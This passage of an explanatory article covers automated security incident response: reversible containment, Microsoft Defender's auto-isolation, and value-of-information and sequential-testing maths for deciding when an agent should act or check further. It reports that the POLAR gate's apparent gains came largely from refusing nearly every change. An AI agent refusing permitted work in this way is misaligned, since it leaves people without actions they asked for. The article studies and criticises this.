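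This lets the system try a repair without being stuck with the result. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Evidence from real use is harder to assess. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 review, covers several other operations agents that companies already use and notes that every report of their results came from the company that built the agent.

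An agent that can undo a bad repair may still fail to find a good one. In Tian and colleagues' long duty runs, the best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the fault but rarely fixed it in time as the load increased. In security work, relying on measurements to decide when to undo an action is also a weakness, because an intruder who can falsify them could make a successful containment look like a failure and get the responder to reverse it.

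Before an agent makes a change, POLAR checks whether the change can be undone. Its designers list which tool reverses which, under what conditions and with what loss, and POLAR searches this list for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, with exact reversals near 1, partial compensation lower and irreversible effects at 0. The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

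Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks with six models in three industries. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 model-industry combinations. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR. In retail, it frequently blocked returns and exchanges, which can be what a customer asked for.

In a further test on airline tasks, a version with no usable undo entries refused nearly every change and improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The full version's gain may therefore have come from refusing changes rather than from finding ways to undo them. A security responder that refused nearly every action would leave an intruder free to continue.

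An agent might also learn from experience which actions it can undo, but *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) tested this only in small grid-world games, where returning to an earlier position is easy.

### Why reversible actions can still do harm

The responder can reconnect an isolated server, but the hours people spent waiting for it are lost. The cost of 6 in the payroll example applies only if somebody notices the isolation and ends it reasonably soon.

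Containment can also destroy evidence. Cutting a computer's power erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), argues that isolating a machine through software is better because it preserves that memory and keeps a connection open for the security team. But isolation still breaks the intruder's live connections, so the team can no longer watch where they lead.

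Isolating the server also warns the intruder that someone has noticed them, and they may delete their traces on other machines or switch to a second stolen account. Reconnecting the server doesn't undo that warning. If the team suspects that the intruder has several footholds, it may do better to find them all before closing any, although the copying continues during the search.

Repeated short outages can add up to a lasting one. Suppose each isolation of the payroll server ends after four hours, and an attacker who can write to the network log forges a new alert as soon as the server comes back. Six forged alerts a day keep the server offline around the clock. If the company loses 6 from each isolation, the seventeenth brings the total loss to 102 on the third day, which is more than the 100 it would lose in a real intrusion. This happens even though the responder could have undone each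 isolation.

### Automatic containment in a commercial product

Microsoft Defender, a widely sold security product, already contains suspected intruders without waiting for a person, through a feature called automatic attack disruption. The feature can disable a user account, or leave it enabled but restrict what a suspected account can do on protected machines. It can also contain a device, and in 2026 Microsoft added a preview of full device isolation.

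trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, an independent analysis, explains how the two device actions differ. When Defender contains a device, the other protected machines refuse to communicate with it, so the action works even if the suspect machine has no Defender software. When Defender isolates a device, software on the suspect machine cuts off its network traffic apart from the link to Microsoft's security service. The preview isolates only employees' workstations, so it wouldn't isolate the payroll server.

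Microsoft claims that a customer's security team can undo every automatic action Defender takes. It also claims that Defender takes containment actions with at least 99% confidence, which Microsoft defines as the precision of its detectors. trackr.live points out that this figure isn't a false alarm rate for any particular company.

The threshold is much higher than in the payroll example, where isolation has the lowest expected loss at any probability of intrusion between 6% and 85%. A vendor may be cautious partly because it doesn't know what an outage would cost each customer, but a threshold this high probably leaves many real intrusions for people to handle.

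Microsoft also describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first alert. The decision took 102 of those seconds and carrying it out took 26. The user had opened the malicious file sometime in the hour before the alert, so the attacker had more than 128 seconds. This is a single case that Microsoft chose to publish.

Isolating a machine can be hard to undo. According to trackr.live, a machine that sends all its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted connection to the office network) can lose contact with Microsoft's service once Defender isolates it. Microsoft provides a script that forces an unresponsive machine out of isolation, but it works only on Windows versions with certain updates. If a machine is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so the isolation could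 begin long after the evidence for it is out of date.

An attacker may also be able to turn the feature against the company. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, tried to make Defender shut down the network it was protecting. CSO Online reports that he built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an attacker using several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's account, and left the network's central login system inaccessible.

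High precision doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The activity looked like an attack, so an alert could be correct and the response could still do more damage than the attacker could have done directly. Disabling the administrator's account could also prevent the company from recovering, since somebody needs a working account with permission to undo the containment. The result comes from one small test network. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but it recommends keeping the feature on and adjusting it for particular users and devices, because even a few minutes' delay can be harmful.

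Enriquez also saw automatic containment cause confusion in a real incident in 2025. After an employee entered a password on a fake website, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The security analysts didn't realise Defender was responsible and thought the attack was spreading, so they called in the organisation's security leadership. A responder should therefore label its actions clearly and tell people about them as they happen.

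### Adding limits to the list

An expiry time keeps a forgotten isolation from lasting for weeks. Microsoft builds an automatic release into its device isolation for this reason. The right expiry time depends on how long the remaining checks take. But it can't stop an attacker from triggering the isolation again, so the responder also needs a cap on how many times, or for how many hours, it may isolate the same machine.

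A second cap should limit how many machines and accounts the responder can contain at once. It would have prevented the complete lockout in Enriquez's test. But an attacker who knows about the cap could use it up with forged alerts on unimportant machines before moving to the real target. When the responder reaches a cap, it should alert a person rather than silently ignore further signals.

Some assets should be exempt from automatic containment, starting with the accounts and connections the company needs to undo it. Exemptions are also risky, because intruders particularly want administrators' accounts, and a long list of exemptions gives them more places to hide. Microsoft advises against exemptions for a similar reason. Partial containment can be a good compromise. According to trackr.live, Defender blocks particular kinds of traffic on critical machines such as domain controllers, which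 handle logins for a whole network, and leaves essential functions running.

For the invented payroll company, part of the finished list might look like this:

| Response | May the responder act alone? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the payroll server | Yes | Four hours at a time, three times a day, and never in the last three hours before the bank's deadline |
| Block an outside address | Yes | Expires after a day, and never applies to the bank or the tax office |
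| Disable the service account | Yes | Only while a separate administrator's account is working |
| Reset the service account's password | No | The payroll team must be ready to update its programs |
| Roll back the payroll software | No | Someone must first check for newer data and known security holes |
| Wipe the payroll server | No | Someone must first copy the evidence and test the backup |

With these limits, forged alerts can keep the payroll server isolated for at most 12 hours a day, at a cost of 18. The company could lower that cost by shortening each isolation, but the responder would then have less time to check whether the alert was real. Before relying on the list, the company should have the responder carry out each permitted action on a test machine, have somebody else change the machine, and then have the responder undo the action using only the access it will have in service.

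## Calculating whether another check is worth its cost

Once the company has its list of permitted responses, the responder can compare acting now with running one more check. In the payroll incident, the check could be paying an outside analyst to examine the server's traffic. It is worth running if it saves more, on average, than the analyst charges. The figures below don't include losses from data an intruder copies during the check.

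The value of information is how much a check is expected to reduce loss by changing what the responder does next, before subtracting the cost of the check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

To calculate it, the responder first finds the move with the lowest expected loss on the evidence it already has. Then, for each result the check could return, it updates the probability of an intrusion and finds the best move again. It averages those losses, weighting each by how probable the result is, and subtracts the average from the loss it started with:

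V = min_a E[L(a)] − Σ_r P(r) × min_a E[L(a) | r]

Here *a* is a possible move, *r* is a possible result, L(*a*) is the loss from that move, and E is an average over what might be true.

### Checks that can't change the decision

In the invented payroll incident, the probability of an intrusion after the unfamiliar login was 40%, and isolating the server was the best move, with an expected loss of 6 (in thousands of dollars, as before). Suppose the responder can run another check that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is an intrusion. A positive result (one that points to an intrusion) would raise the probability to 73%, and a negative result would lower it to 14%.

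Isolation is still the best move at both 73% and 14%, even though either result would change the responder's belief a lot. The expected loss is 6 with or without the check, so the check has no value and the responder shouldn't run it if it adds any loss. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that, in general, each move is best over a range of beliefs, and information that can't move the belief out of the current range has no value.

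The earlier login check was worth about $1,100. A familiar login would have let the responder close the alert at an expected loss of $4,700 instead of $6,000, saving about $1,300, and 85% of such alerts turn out to have a familiar login (0.85 × $1,300 ≈ $1,100).

That value disappears once intruders connect from familiar machines as often as harmless programs do. A responder that still uses the old figures then loses 9.6 on average, compared with 6 for isolating the server without looking at the logins, so the check increases the average loss even if performing it adds no loss of its own.

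All the benefit of a check comes from being able to switch to a different move. Scoring a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the move the responder already has in mind is a natural mistake that leaves this benefit out. Wang and colleagues prove that this score can never be positive, so a responder using it would never check anything. For example, leaving the server alone at a 30% probability of intrusion has an expected loss of 30. A check that is right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of coming back positive, which would raise that loss to 79. A negative result would lower it to 4.5. The average is still 30.

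### How isolation changes the value of a check

If the probability of an intrusion is *p*, leaving the server alone has an expected loss of 100*p*, and wiping and rebuilding it has an expected loss of 40(1 − *p*). Isolating the server has an expected loss of 6, which is lower than both when *p* is between 6% and 85%.

If isolation isn't available, perhaps because the management connection is down and the responder couldn't reconnect the server afterwards, the choice is between leaving the server alone and rebuilding it. The better choice changes when 100*p* = 40(1 − *p*), at about 29%.

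The next table follows an independent check that is right 90% of the time, starting from a 30% probability of intrusion.

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of intrusion afterwards | Best move and loss without isolation | Best move and loss with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34% | 79% | Rebuild, 8.2 | Isolate, 6 |
| Negative | 66% | 4.5% | Leave alone, 4.5 | Leave alone, 4.5 |
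| Average loss with the check | | | 5.8 | 5.04 |
| Loss without the check | | | 28 | 6 |
| Value of the check | | | 22.2 | 0.96 |

The check is worth $22,200 if isolation is not an option and $960 if it is. When the responder can isolate, a positive result does not change the decision, because it raises the probability to only 79%, below the 85% that would justify rebuilding. The check then helps only when a negative result lets the responder avoid a needless isolation.

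Isolation and the check are close substitutes in this example. Isolation alone reduces the expected loss from 28 to 6, the check alone reduces it to 5.8, and having both reduces it only to 5.04. When isolation is the best move, even a perfect check would be worth no more than 6, the expected loss that remains.

The value also changes a great deal with the starting probability. These are the figures for the same check:

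| Probability before the check | Value without isolation | Value with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6% | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 22.2 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 17.6 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 0 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.96 |

When isolation is available, the check is worth most at 6% and 85%, because two moves are tied there and almost any evidence breaks the tie. It is least useful to this responder near the middle, and worth very little at 40%, even though an analyst would probably most want more evidence there, when the case could go either way.

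Being able to isolate the server sometimes makes a check more valuable. When the probability of intrusion is 85%, a responder that can't isolate the server should rebuild it whatever the check finds, since even a negative result leaves a 39% probability of intrusion. If it can isolate the server, a negative result lets it switch to that less disruptive action. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) summarises a consistent older finding by Jones and Ostroy that information is worth more to people whose choices are easier to reverse, but not necessarily to people with more choices. The table also assumes that the responder stops checking once it isolates the server. If it keeps checking, later results can still reduce its losses.

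### Why a second check can be worth more than the first

It seems obvious that each further check should be worth less than the one before. In the payroll example it isn't true.

If the probability is again 30% and isolation is available, the first check is worth 0.96. If that check comes back positive, the responder can consider a second one, equally reliable and independent of the first. There is a 74% chance that the second check is also positive, which would raise the probability from 79% to 97%. Rebuilding would then have an expected loss of only 1.1, compared with 6 for isolating, so the second check is worth about 3.6. The first check is worth less because a positive result raises the probability only to 79%, below the 85% at which rebuilding becomes better than isolating.

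If the second check is also positive, a third is worth about 0.27. The responder is already going to rebuild, and only a negative result, which has a 12% chance, would change that decision.

The second check is worth nearly as much, about 3.3, if the first one was negative. The probability would then be 4.5%, and the responder would plan to leave the server alone. A positive second result would raise the probability back to 30% and prevent a serious mistake.

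This calculation requires checks that can't be wrong for the same reason. Reading the same network log again doesn't qualify, because evidence that one party can forge can raise the agent's confidence only up to a limit, however often the agent reads it.

Economists have studied this pattern since a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. They showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing. If more information is worth something, each addition must therefore be worth more than the last over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the result to a much wider class of problems. They found that the conditions are restrictive, but that rising returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model. One consequence is that people should buy either no information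 or enough of it to matter.

A responder can get this wrong by looking only one check ahead. Suppose each check adds a loss of 1.5. The first check alone reduces the expected loss by 0.96, so a responder that considers only that check will isolate the server immediately, at a loss of 6. But two checks together reduce the expected loss to 1.66. Adding 3 for the checks themselves gives 4.66, which is better than isolating immediately.

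*BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) uses a one-step rule in a system that searches documents to answer questions. When the evidence isn't good enough to answer, the system estimates the chance that one more search would make it good enough, and searches again only if that chance is at least 10%. On six sets of 100 questions, it scored 0.572 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.555 for a fixed schedule of searches, and used 39% fewer tokens. The rule rightly depends on whether another search would change what the system can do, but the 10% threshold ignores how much harm a wrong answer would do. That may be fine for trivia questions, but a responder would need a different threshold for every combination of losses. Because the rule looks only one search ahead, it could also give up on a question that needs two more, just as the one-step responder isolates the payroll server too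 soon.

### When returns do diminish

The value of further checks has to fall eventually, because there is only so much loss to avoid. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) shows how fast it falls for someone who decides in advance how many independent signals to buy. When *n* is large, the value of the *n*th signal is roughly proportional to ρ^n / √*n*, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is lower for better signals. For a check that is right 90% of the time, ρ is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.6.

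The payroll figures show how uneven the decline can be. If the responder commits in advance to a fixed number of checks, starting from 30%, each one adds this much value:

| Check | Value it adds |
|---|---|
| First | 0.96 |
| Second | 3.38 |
| Third | 0.24 |
| Fourth | 0.91 |
| Fifth | 0.07 |

The fourth check adds more than the third because one positive cancels one negative. The responder rebuilds only if positives outnumber negatives by at least two, and can first reach that lead only after an even number of checks. Moscarini and Smith's proof of a steady decline excludes checks like this one, whose results always move the odds up or down by the same factor. Real checks vary in strength, which should smooth out the ups and downs, though the early rise can remain.

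Their formula also suggests that the number of checks worth running grows only logarithmically as the price per check falls. As a rough guide, if a check that is right 90% of the time became ten times cheaper, a responder would be justified in running four or five more of them. So even an automated responder that can run searches for a fraction of a cent has no reason to run hundreds.

Returns can diminish from the first check when the responder chooses from a continuous range. Bikhchandani and Mamer studied someone who has to estimate an unknown quantity and whose loss is the square of the error. Suppose an operations responder is estimating how much traffic to provide for, and its initial uncertainty is as large as the error in a single measurement. If its expected loss starts at 1, it falls to 1/2 after one measurement, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. Each measurement shifts the estimate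 a little, and the responder can adjust the capacity to match without waiting for the estimate to cross a threshold.

This doesn't hold for every estimation problem. Chade and Schlee give an example, also with a quadratic payoff, in which the value of each additional observation keeps rising. Bikhchandani and Mamer's result needs further conditions on the signals, which several common statistical models meet. It also assumes that guessing too high is as bad as guessing too low, but a company usually loses more from having too little capacity than too much.

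Whitmeyer argues that diminishing returns are more common than the earlier papers suggest if the decision-maker can choose what kind of information to get. He measures information by how far it is expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs, and assumes that the decision-maker always gets the most useful information of a given amount. Returns then never increase as the amount grows. The proof relies on choosing at random whether to investigate. Someone limited to half the information from a decisive investigation can toss a coin and run the whole investigation only on heads, which gives at least half the value on average.

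For a security team, the equivalent would be to investigate some alerts thoroughly instead of glancing at all of them. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* similarly concludes that when choosing the best of many identical-looking alternatives, it's often better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements evenly. A security team would have to choose unpredictably which alerts to skip, because an intruder who knew which ones it ignored could hide among them.

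### When an error would be too costly to justify checking

So far only the probability has changed. Wang and colleagues hold the evidence fixed and vary the loss from a mistake. Their example is an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. It can ship to that address, check it first, or decline to ship. If the parcel contains routine documents, a mistake would do little harm, so the agent should ship without checking. If the parcel is valuable, the agent should confirm the address first, even though its memory is just as reliable.

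They prove that, as the cost of a mistake rises, the best choice can change from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without a check. To see why, suppose there is a 20% chance that the address is wrong, a check is right 90% of the time and costs 0.5, declining costs 5, and shipping to a wrong address costs θ.

Shipping without a check has an expected cost of 0.2θ. If the agent checks, it pays 0.5. There is a 2% chance that the address is wrong and the check confirms it anyway, which costs θ. There is also a 26% chance that the check disputes the address, in which case the agent declines at a cost of 5. The total is:

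0.5 + 0.02θ + 0.26 × 5 = 1.8 + 0.02θ

This equals the cost of shipping unchecked when θ is 10, and the cost of declining when θ is 160. So the agent should ship if a mistake would cost less than 10, check if it would cost between 10 and 160, and decline above that. These are the expected costs at three levels:

| Cost of a mistake | Ship unchecked | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
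| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | Ship |
| 50 | 10 | 2.8 | 5 | Check |
| 200 | 40 | 5.5 | 5 | Decline |

When a mistake means a loss of 200, the check can't help. Even after it confirms the address, there is a 2.7% chance that the address is wrong, so the expected loss from acting is 5.4 (2.7% of 200). The agent would decline whatever the check found, so checking would only lose it 0.5.

Higher stakes justify more checking only up to a point, after which the agent needs a better check rather than more use of the same one. If the check were right 99% of the time, it would be worth running until a mistake cost 1,735. With a perfect check costing 0.5, there would be no such upper limit.

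Declining corresponds to isolating the payroll server, which has a known, moderate cost whether or not there is an intrusion and avoids the worst outcome. Proceeding corresponds to leaving the server alone and trusting that the transfer is harmless. The match isn't perfect, since an agent that declines does nothing, while a responder that isolates a server has to act. With a 10% probability of intrusion, an isolation cost of 6, and a check that costs 0.5 and is right 90% of the time, the responder should check first if a missed intrusion would cost between about 18 and 442. In the payroll incident it would cost 100, so the check is worth running. If the server held records whose theft would cost 500, the responder should isolate it immediately, because even a clean result from this check alone wouldn't justify leaving it connected.

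### Testing the calculation on outdated memories

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, which does this calculation before an agent makes any change. It lists the remembered facts that the proposed action depends on and estimates the probability that each is wrong, using features such as the memory's age, its source and whether anything contradicts it. It then calculates the value of each available check. If at least one is worth more than its cost, it runs the best one and recalculates. If no single check is worth its cost, it looks two checks ahead for a pair that is. If it finds none, it allows or declines the action. A separate safety rule blocks any action whose expected loss or chance of harm is too high.

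The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent sends messages and changes phone settings. An agent first used the tools to gather memories. The researchers then secretly changed some facts in the simulated world, or left them alone, and let the agent work from memory until it proposed its first change. The test set had 640 of these cases, each run three times with different random errors in the checks. The gate's scores exclude 40 cases in which the agent chose the wrong action for reasons unrelated to its memories. In two-thirds of the remaining cases, the proposed action would have done harm.

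They compared AMV-Guard with simple rules that either always proceed or check everything, and with adapted versions of two published methods. One method picks checks by how doubtful and important each belief looks, and the other weighs the cost of a check. The most similar alternative was a static rule that had the same information as AMV-Guard but chose its checks in advance instead of revising the choice after each result.

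| Method | Average checking cost | Harmful actions carried out (share of all cases) | Cases in which an action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 23.7% | 62.7% |
| Probe doubtful beliefs | 2.02 | 49.0% | 87.0% |
| Cost-aware checking | 0.12 | 63.6% | 96.9% |
| Static rule | 1.84 | 0% | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less than the static rule's, and neither method let a harmful action through. The rule that checked everything cost more and was much less safe, because it accepted whatever the checks reported without testing whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

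AMV-Guard allowed an action in only 44% of cases, but only a third of the original proposals were safe, and it allowed all of those. The rest of the 44% were actions that the agent revised after a check showed that a memory was wrong. In 32% of cases the agent finished without needing to act, and in 24% AMV-Guard declined. Harm still occurred in 7% of all runs, almost all of it because the agent had misunderstood the task or picked the wrong action. AMV-Guard isn't designed to catch those errors.

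On the development cases, a version that looked only one check ahead stopped early, as in the payroll example. It hardly checked anything, so it allowed only 17% of the safe actions. Looking two checks ahead raised this to 100%, again with no harmful actions, while the average checking cost rose from 0.06 to 1.21.

The calculation also depended on good probabilities. When the researchers replaced their estimates with the raw confidence scores recorded with the memories, the system ran no checks and carried out harmful actions in 66% of cases. The scores were so overconfident that no check seemed worth running. A responder that uses a language model's stated confidence as its probability of an intrusion could fail in the same way, so the company should first compare that confidence with the outcomes of past alerts.

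The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment with different apps and a different way of running the agent. The researchers tested only the core calculation there, on 100 tasks. It cut the cost of checking by 21% compared with the static rule, but harmful actions went ahead in 7.9% of cases, and the agent completed 28% of its tasks, compared with 30.5% under the static rule. With so few tasks, the differences in harm and task completion could easily be due to chance. In ToolSandbox, the system also cut costs with two other language models, by 42% and 59%, although with one of them it allowed fewer actions than the static rule did.

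None of these tests used forged security evidence. The memories were wrong because the world had changed, and some checks were noisy or contradicted each other, but nobody was trying to deceive the agent. The system also had accurate information about how reliable each check was, whereas an intruder would try to make a check look more reliable than it is.

In the shipping example, suppose a forger can turn half of the results that should dispute a wrong address into confirmations. Checking is then worthwhile only when a mistake would cost between about 15 and 33, rather than between 10 and 160. An agent that didn't know about the forger would still check an address when a mistake would cost 100, and would ship if the check confirmed it. That would cost the agent about 12 on average, while declining would cost 5.

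## Acting first and checking afterwards

The calculations so far ignored what happens while a check runs. In the payroll incident, an intruder who is copying files will keep copying them until somebody intervenes. Suppose an intrusion does $10,000 of damage an hour and isolating the server costs $1,000 an hour. Both figures are invented.

### What waiting costs

If *p* is the probability of an intrusion, the expected damage per hour of checking is 10*p* if the server stays connected and 1 if it is isolated. Isolating the server during the check therefore reduces the expected damage when *p* is above 10%. At 30%, the expected damage over a two-hour check is 6 if the server stays connected (0.3 × 10 × 2) and 2 if it is isolated.

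This type of isolation is a hold, meaning a reversible containment that has a set end time and stays in place while checks continue.

The earlier loss table put the threshold for isolating the server at 6% because it compared whole incidents. Closing the alert during a real intrusion leads to a loss of 100, from ten hours of copying, and isolating the server prevents all of that for a loss of 6. A hold prevents only the copying that would happen during the check, since the responder will decide again once it has the result. If the probability of an intrusion is 8%, closing the alert has an expected loss of 8, compared with 6 for isolating the server, so the responder shouldn't close the alert. But if it can get an answer in two hours, it should check with the server connected, because the expected loss over those two hours is 1.6, compared with 2 for a hold.

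The figure of 1 an hour also leaves out part of the cost. The payroll company's list of permitted responses allows four hours of isolation at a time, at a cost of 6, but four hours at 1 an hour comes to only 4. The other 2 could be a fixed cost of interrupting jobs that somebody then has to restart. Isolation for *t* hours would then cost 2 + *t* and prevent expected damage of 10*pt*, so it would be worthwhile when *p* is above 10% + 20%/*t*.

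| Length of the check | A hold pays above this probability |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Never |
| 30 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 30% |
| 2 hours | 20% |
| 4 hours | 15% |

At 30%, the damage from the two-hour hold is now 4, which is still less than 6. But if a check takes only a few minutes, such as looking up where the service account logged in from, the responder should run it before touching the server, because at the initial 10%, the expected damage from five minutes of copying is less than 0.1.

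### How fast intruders move

These sums assume that damage builds up evenly, but it often doesn't. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measured "breakout time", which is how long criminal intruders take to reach a second system after getting into the first. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike reports as a 65% increase in speed since 2024. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began taking data out within four minutes of getting in.

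These figures count from when the intruder gets in, and the alert comes later, so the responder usually has less than 29 minutes. If a breakout from the payroll server would add a one-off loss of 40 and could happen during a two-hour check, the expected loss from checking with the server connected rises from 6 to 18. The loss from a hold stays at 4, provided the hold starts before the breakout.

Other intruders go unnoticed for weeks or months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers. Two more hours of checking add little to the harm from an intruder who has been inside for months, unless that intruder is taking something new.

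Mandiant also measured how quickly criminals who break in hand over access to a second group, which may then launch a ransomware attack. The median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations. Both CrowdStrike and Mandiant sell protection against fast intruders and see mainly the incidents that customers bring to them.

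### Running a hold

For a two-hour check on the payroll server, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Start.** The responder starts a hold if the probability of an intrusion is above 20% and the list of permitted responses allows it. It adds one isolation rule, confirms that it can still reach the server through the management connection, and tells the payroll team and the analyst on duty what it has done and why.
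2. **Set the expiry.** The hold ends after three hours, which leaves some slack for a slow check. A timer outside both the server and the responder enforces this, so that a crash can't leave the server cut off. An intruder who can delay the checks would gain from an automatic release, so the responder calls a person half an hour before the end if it still has no answer.
3. **Check.** The responder chooses checks whose results the suspected intruder couldn't have written, and runs them side by side. Two one-hour checks take one hour of isolation if they run together and two if they don't.
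4. **Release.** If the probability falls below 10%, the responder removes its own rule and reconnects the server. It keeps the alert open until the probability is below 6%.
5. **Escalate.** If the probability rises above 85%, the responder keeps the server isolated and asks a person to approve the rebuild, since the list doesn't let it wipe the server alone.

The responder starts the hold when the probability reaches 20% but doesn't release it until the probability drops below 10%. The thresholds differ because taking the server offline has a fixed cost of 2. Before the hold, the responder has to count that cost, which raises the threshold for a two-hour check to 20%. Once the server is offline, the company has already lost the 2, so another hour of isolation costs only 1 and is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. Releasing the server too early could mean incurring the fixed cost again,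 which is a reason to set the release threshold below 10%.

With a single threshold, the responder could repeatedly isolate and reconnect the server. If the threshold were 20% and successive log entries moved the probability from 22% to 17%, then to 21%, 16% and 23%, the responder would isolate the server three times, at a fixed cost of 6, and interrupt the payroll jobs each time. With separate thresholds for isolating and reconnecting, it would isolate the server once. Separate thresholds also make it harder for someone who can write a few log entries to make the responder isolate and reconnect the server at will.

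In the payroll incident, the unfamiliar login raises the probability of an intrusion to 40%, so the responder would start a hold and call finance on a number it already had. Suppose finance confirms a change of provider in 90% of harmless cases and in 3% of intrusions, either because someone has fooled the staff or because a real change happened at the same time. A confirmation would lower the probability to about 2%, and the responder would reconnect the server and close the alert. If finance had never heard of a new provider, the probability would rise to about 87%, enough to ask for a rebuild.

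### Wald's sequential test

Most evidence is weaker than that call, so the responder needs a rule for when to stop collecting it. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard one during the Second World War. After each result, the tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the results so far. If the product reaches an upper limit, the tester stops and accepts one explanation (here, an intrusion), and if it falls to a lower limit, the tester stops and accepts the other. Otherwise, the tester collects another result.

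The limits follow from the error rates that the company will accept. Say it allows false alarms in 1% of harmless cases and misses in 5% of intrusions:

Upper limit = (1 − 0.05) / 0.01 = 95

Lower limit = 0.05 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.05

Any sequence of results that ends the test at the upper limit is at least 95 times as probable in an intrusion as in a harmless case, so the same is true of all such sequences combined. Their total probability in an intrusion can't exceed 100%, so in a harmless case it can't be much more than 1%. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, with the two cases swapped. Both formulas are approximations, because the ratio usually passes a limit instead of landing exactly on it.

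If an independent check is right 90% of the time, each positive result multiplies the ratio by 9 and each negative one divides it by 9. Two positives in a row give 81, which isn't enough, so the responder declares an intrusion when positives outnumber negatives by three. It declares the case harmless when negatives lead by two. On average, this takes about 2.5 checks if the case is harmless and 3.7 if it's an intrusion. If the responder had to fix the number of checks in advance, it would need five every time to meet the same error limits.

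The test fails when all the evidence comes from a channel that someone may have forged. The ratio for the forgeable network log peaks near 14, so it never reaches 95. If the alarms kept coming, the ratio would fall to the lower limit after 57 of them, and the test would classify the case as harmless. A responder that ignored the possibility of forgery would make the opposite mistake and declare an intrusion at the third alarm.

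The agent can either consult another channel or take an action that needs less evidence. Two alarms from the network log and one from the server's own monitor have a joint likelihood ratio of about 109, even if intruders silence the monitor half the time. That exceeds the upper limit, provided nobody can forge both channels. If the agent instead relies on a single alarm from the forgeable log, the probability of an intrusion rises from 10% to 41%, which is easily enough to justify a two-hour hold.

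Wald's limits also don't depend on how common intrusions are. With a prior of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 95 gives a 91% probability of an intrusion, which is enough to justify a rebuild. If only 1 alert in 1,000 were real, the same ratio would give 9%. The company should therefore calculate its limits from its prior and its losses where it knows them. For the payroll server, a rebuild needs a ratio of 51, and closing the alert needs one below 0.57. The limit for closing is much easier to meet than Wald's 0.05 because isolating a harmless server also costs money.

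### Choosing the moment to act

Wald's test assumes that the answer is fixed before the test begins and that nothing gets worse while it runs. But a responder watching a network has to deal with intrusions that can start at any time and do more harm the longer they last. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. At each step the responder either stops, which here means taking a defensive action, or waits for more evidence.

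*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) applies this theory to a company network. Every 30 seconds, the defender counts severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts. It uses these counts to update its belief state, which is the probability that an intrusion is under way given everything it has seen so far.

In the model, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting in each step, so the defender first raises a belief of 10% to 10.9%. It then applies the likelihood ratio of the new counts as usual. A ratio of 6 would bring the belief to 42%. The first adjustment makes the belief rise gradually unless reassuring evidence lowers it. If an intruder silenced every monitor, and the defender knew that this silence was uninformative, the defender's belief would climb from zero to 63% in 100 steps.

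The defender earns a small reward for each step in which it keeps the service running, loses more for each step of an intrusion, and gains from acting while an intrusion is in progress. Hammar and Stadler prove that the best rule is to wait until the defender's belief that an intrusion is in progress reaches a threshold, then act.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single action. Suppose acting is the best choice when the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way is 40%, and also when it is 80%. A belief of 60% is equivalent to a fair coin toss between the two. If someone told the defender how the coin had landed, it would act either way, and it can't do better without that information, so acting must also be best at 60%. The beliefs at which the defender should act therefore form one unbroken range. The range includes 100%, because waiting when an intrusion is certain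 only adds to the damage, so it runs from some threshold up to 100%.

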